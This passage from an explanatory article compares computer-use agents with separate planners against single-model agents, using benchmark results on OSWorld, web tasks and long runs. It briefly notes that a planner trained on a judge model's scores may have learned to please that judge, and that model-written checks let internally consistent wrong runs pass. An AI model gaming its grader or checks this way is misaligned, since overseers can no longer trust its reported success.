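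In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues built the maps from two thirds of the runs and tested on the rest. The gain shrank to 1.88 points. Of the 36 combinations of agent and task, 17 improved, 16 didn't change and 3 got worse. These scores measure single steps in short tasks, so they don't show whether the method would help an agent finish a long task across several applications.

### How one wrong value causes many failures

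The earlier calculation that 20 sub-goals, each with a 97% success rate, give a 54% chance of completing the task assumed that failures are independent. They aren't when several sub-goals use the same value.

Suppose five sub-goals use the wage from the tax return, and the agent finds the right wage 90% of the time. Each sub-goal then succeeds 97% of the time if the wage is right and always fails if it is wrong. The success rate for any one sub-goal is $0.9 \times 0.97 = 87.3\%$. For all five, the true rate and the rate predicted by assuming independence are

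$$0.9 \times 0.97^5 \approx 77\%, \qquad 0.873^5 \approx 51\%.$$

Both cases have the same average number of failed sub-goals, but the shared wage concentrates the failures in fewer runs. One run in ten gets all five wrong. Testing each sub-goal separately with the right wage would hide this, because each would score 97%. Coding agents on ChainSWE similarly fixed fewer bugs when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

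Checks are also less useful when they rely on the same value. If five independent checks each catch half of all errors, together they will catch about 97% of errors. But if all five compare the wage with the spreadsheet, none will detect that the spreadsheet contains the wrong year's figure.

Hu and colleagues' own checks had this problem. Of the 135 final checks that a language model wrote for the original tasks, 76 referred only to values produced during the run, so a run could pass if its values were wrong but consistent with each other. Until they tied the checks to known correct values and compared the results with the correct results, the median workflow exposed none of the deliberately introduced errors.

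Repairs become harder as the value spreads. The check-and-retry calculation assumed that one new attempt at a sub-goal could fix a failure. Once the wage is in four places, the agent has to correct all of them. If it has a 90% chance of correcting each one, it completes the repair 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). This may be one reason why agents in CUA-Recovery so rarely recovered fully after noticing an error.

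The planner can make such errors easier to find by recording where each value came from. If a note contains only the wage, a verifier can't tell from it which return the wage came from. If the note also says "2023 return", the verifier can reopen the list of returns, see that there is one for 2024, and use the task graph to find every sub-goal that used the wrong figure.

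## Separate planners compared with a single model

Part of the planner's role is to record where each value came from. In some systems, a separate planner writes sub-goals for workers. In a single-model agent, the model that operates the applications also keeps the plan, sometimes as a written checklist, and revises it as it goes.

### What a separate planner gains and costs

Each worker starts with little more than its instruction in context, while a single-model agent keeps the history of its earlier steps. If the single agent reread every earlier step at each new step, it would read about 122,000 step records over the 493-step expense run. Ten workers taking 49 steps each would read about 12,000. A single agent can avoid this rereading by dropping old screenshots, but it loses the Menlo Park receipt that way.

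The worker pays for its fresh context in lost detail, as the system that Yu and colleagues tested did in Chrome and GIMP.

Parallel work can save time. If a task takes $n$ steps, its degree of parallelism is $P$, and each of $g$ handovers costs as much time as $h$ steps, the whole task takes about

$$\frac{n}{P} + g\,h.$$

With $n = 493$, $P = 2$, $g = 10$ and $h = 3$, the expense claim would take the same time as 277 steps. If every sub-goal had to wait for the previous one, $P$ would be 1 and the planner would lengthen the run to 523 steps.

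Independent checking is a weaker reason to separate the planner, because a single-model agent can also have a separate verifier, as VLAA-GUI does. But a separate planner can reject an impossible task before any worker starts. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, capable planners recognised such tasks more reliably than single agents. With Qwen-122B as planner, the system used 1,200 to 1,300 tokens before it stopped, about half as many as the same model used alone.

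### Agent S3

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) removed the planner from Agent S2, a desktop agent that rewrites its sub-goals after each one. They then added a coding agent and called the result Agent S3. They ran all three versions on GPT-5, with up to 100 steps for each of 361 OSWorld tasks.

| Version | Success | Model calls per task | Time per task |
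|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, with planner and worker | 48.8% | 73.6 | 39.4 minutes |
| Agent S2 without the planner | 57.9% | 41.4 | 18.9 minutes |
| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35.1 | 14.9 minutes |

Without the planner, the agent completed about 33 more tasks in less than half the time. It saved most of that time by making fewer calls, since the average call took 27 seconds without the planner and 32 with it.

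Agent S3's main model can still delegate some work, such as a bulk edit, to the coding agent, which writes and runs programs for up to 20 steps, then reports what to check on the screen. The main model decides when to delegate and can change its plan at any step. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that current models can keep a short plan in context, and that a separate planner's sub-goals can go out of date.

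That explanation is plausible, but Agent S2 was a weak baseline. It runs one worker at a time, so it has the overhead of a planner without the benefit of parallel work, and its developers built it around models from early 2025. The tasks are also short, so a single model rarely needs to retain much information.

### How a model learns to plan

A model that works without a separate planner must have learned to plan during training. One way to teach this is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce a stronger model's written reasoning and actions. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), training on human demonstrations alone raised a model's score from 14.9 to 17.2. Adding nine actions per step from a stronger model, along with that model's reasoning, raised the score to 36.0. The larger set had ten times as many actions, so the reasoning may not account for the whole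 gain.

With reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the choices in its better runs more likely. *SCALECUA* (2026) applies this to whole tasks whose results a program can check, and the same 9-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld rose from 41.8% to 68.7%. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) also identifies the model's weak areas after each round and uses them to choose the next tasks. Neither approach distinguishes improvements in planning from improvements in clicking.

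Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, trained only the planner and left the worker unchanged. Their system makes eight attempts at each of 320 web tasks. A judge model gives attempt $i$ a score $r_i$ of 1, 3 or 5, and every plan in that attempt receives the same credit:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts score 5 and the other six score 1, each plan in the two better attempts gets a credit of about 1.7, and each plan in the others gets about −0.6. A bad plan in a successful attempt is therefore rewarded as much as the good ones. If all eight attempts fail, their scores are equal and the planner learns nothing. For a task that succeeds one time in ten, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time.

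Rewards for individual sub-goals would ease both problems. An expense run with nine good sub-goals and one bad attachment would still earn credit for the nine. But someone has to judge each sub-goal, and critics often lack the necessary information about the application.

To compare training methods, Wu and colleagues also trained a single model on the same tasks. The table shows average success on web tasks:

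| Version | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Single model, trained | 26.1% | 30.3% |
| Planner, worker and memory, untrained | 27.4% | 35.2% |
| Planner, worker and memory, with the planner trained | 35.1% | 35.8% |

Training the planner added 7.7 points with the older model but only 0.6 with the newer one. The separate design did better in both cases, but it also had a memory of successful runs on four of the test sites and made three model calls per step.

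The model that scored the planner's training also graded most of the test, so the planner may have learned to produce plans that this model scores highly. On 100 Wikipedia tasks graded against known answers, training the planner raised the older model's success from 41% to 44% and lowered the newer one's from 54% to 51%. Wikipedia was not among the training sites, however, which may explain these results instead.

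On the four sites used for training, the older model averaged 48% when only the planner was trained, 40% when only the worker was, and 41% when both were trained as one shared model. Wu and colleagues suggest that long-range planning and precise clicking are hard to learn together in one set of weights. They didn't test joint training with separate weights.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

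Agent S3's improvement over Agent S2 has several causes, which are easy to mistake for one. Running on GPT-5, with ten attempts per task and a judge to pick the best, Agent S3 scored 69.9%, 21.1 points more than Agent S2. Removing the planner accounts for 9.1 of those points, the coding agent for 4.7 and the extra attempts for 7.3.

A gain can also come from a stronger planner model. Koh and colleagues tried other planners with the same small worker on the 36 OSWorld tasks from their edit-budget test. Success was 33.3% with GPT-5.4 mini, 41.7% with Qwen3.6-27B and 58.3% with Claude Opus 4.6.

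The alternative to a separate planner is to let the strong model do the work itself. Koh and colleagues cite a score of 72.7% for Opus 4.6 on OSWorld, compared with the 48.5% they measured when it directed Qwen3.6-27B workers. The test setups differed, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 24 points. A strong planner can improve a cheap worker's results and still leave them well below what the strong model achieves alone.

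A fair test of structure should therefore change who writes the plan and keep the following the same:

- the model in every role;
- the tools and the program around the model;
- the computation, including calls, tokens, steps and time;
- the number of attempts;
- the information available, including memory and examples;
- the effort spent on improving each design's prompts;
- the tasks and the grader, with enough runs to rule out luck.

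The program around a model can greatly affect its score. Fortune (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one such program and 66% with the standard one. Tools can have a similar effect. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 32.9% of 729 business tasks with a fixed set of narrow functions and 72.7% with a command line, partly because some tasks needed operations that the functions didn't offer. Computation is also easy to overlook. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts both the step limit and the number of past screenshots as computation, because both affect cost and accuracy.

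Extra text can also change an agent's behaviour regardless of its content. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) controls for this by comparing planning information with a sham text on 23 retail tasks. Success was 7.2 points higher with the real plan (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), so the content of a plan seems to help, whoever writes it.

Even careful comparisons can change more than one thing at once. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares two teams with identical workers, prompts, tools and models. Only one team's manager has the authority to order corrections, but that manager also sees the team's whole shared record, while the other manager sees only the latest output.

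### How the studies compare

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a team of a planner, worker and critic with a single agent on 134 household tasks in a text simulation, using the same 7-billion-parameter model throughout. The team completed 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent 75.4%. The title is slightly misleading, because the two designs had equal budgets only during the search for good prompts. In the test itself, the team completed only two more tasks than the single agent despite making 1.8 times as many calls.

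| Comparison | What else differed | Effect of the separate planner |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 | 78% more calls with the planner | −9.1 points on OSWorld |
| Koh and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Up to four workers at once, and retries | +1.1 on OSWorld, +23.5 on Odysseys |
| Dylan and colleagues, 7B model | 1.8 times as many calls | +1.5 on household tasks |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no memory | An extra planner call at each step | +28.3 on four websites |

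Although each row uses the same model in every role, none keeps computation equal. This makes Agent S3's result more convincing, since the flat design performed better with less computation, but it makes the gains in the other rows harder to interpret.

The Odysseys result is the strongest evidence for a separate planner, but time may explain part of it. Multi-agent runs had a three-hour limit, and the single agent's median run took 2.7 hours. If the same limit applied to the single agent, many of its runs probably ended before it had finished, while the multi-agent system's four workers could do more in that time. Getting more done in three hours would help a user in a hurry, but it wouldn't show that the team plans better.

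The gain in the last row also shrank with a stronger model. In the same test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding a planner raised success by 4.7 points, from 36.0% to 40.7%.

Studies of other kinds of work found similar results. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that one model working through a team's workflow matched the team on a travel-planning benchmark at lower cost. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat five team designs when both could use the same number of thinking tokens, except when the model made poor use of its context. That exception matters for computer use because agents are most likely to lose track of what they have read in runs of several hundred steps.

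### One planner that also acts

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that falls between the two designs. Its main agent plans and does most of the work itself, using code that reads and changes files and application data. It hands sub-goals to helpers with fresh contexts about four times per task. The system stores a checklist outside the conversation and adds it to the main agent's context at every turn, so the plan remains available when the system summarises older material.

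With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct fully completed 26.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, compared with 20.6% for the same model in the benchmark's own setup, a difference of about seven tasks. Most of that difference probably comes from using code instead of screenshots. When Yang and colleagues put screen control back in the main agent, the partial score dropped from 61.6% to 51.3%, below the 54.8% of the benchmark's own setup. StateAct also reduced the cost per task from about $72 to $7.80.

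Deeper delegation added little. Helpers could delegate to helpers of their own, but agents did so on only 7 of 108 tasks and never went beyond one level. The separate final check also had limited value. It caught missing or unsaved results but passed 68 of the 76 imperfect tasks that reached it, mostly because it couldn't recognise wrong values.

### What current products do

Koh and colleagues observe that most of today's computer-use agents are single agents that work through a task in sequence. Anthropic's developer guide describes this design, although developers can add a planner around its agent loop. In web research, however, Anthropic and Yutori have both described products with several agents.

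OpenAI documents some features that help a single model keep its plan. In September 2026, it introduced an experimental option in Codex, its program for running agents, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when its context fills up and search what it saw earlier. Astra can also ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. These features reduce the need for a separate planner, but OpenAI presents the notes mainly as an aid to long coding sessions.

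The launch announcement mentions no separate planner for computer use, but the system may still have one, since a company can add or remove a planner without telling users. Public accounts of Siri AI and Gemini's phone automation mostly describe which apps the assistants can operate, and do not specify whether one model or several write the plan.

### When each design makes sense

For a short task with a capable model, the single-model agent is the better default because it is cheaper and faster and doesn't lose details in handovers. Separate workers make more sense when a task is too long for the agent to keep what it needs in its context, but notes and searchable history may solve the same problem at lower cost.

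The chance to do work in parallel is a stronger reason to use a separate planner than a task's length alone. With Opus 4.6 as planner, the system Koh and colleagues tested raised success on price comparisons from 3.7% to 33.9%. On the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, many of which can't be divided much, success rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

A weak or cheap worker needs more direction, but pairing it with a strong planner can still save a lot of money, as it did in ScopeAct. If the budget allows for using the strong model throughout, a separate planner is worth adding only if it saves time or improves checking.

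When errors have serious consequences, a separate verifier and the user's approval matter more than whether a separate model writes the plan. A separate planner is valuable for safety if it never receives the screen's contents, like the one Foerster and colleagues built.

The expense claim has parts that suit each design. Separate workers could do the four lookups at the same time and return each value with its source. One agent should then fill in the report and submit it, so that no two workers change the draft at once.
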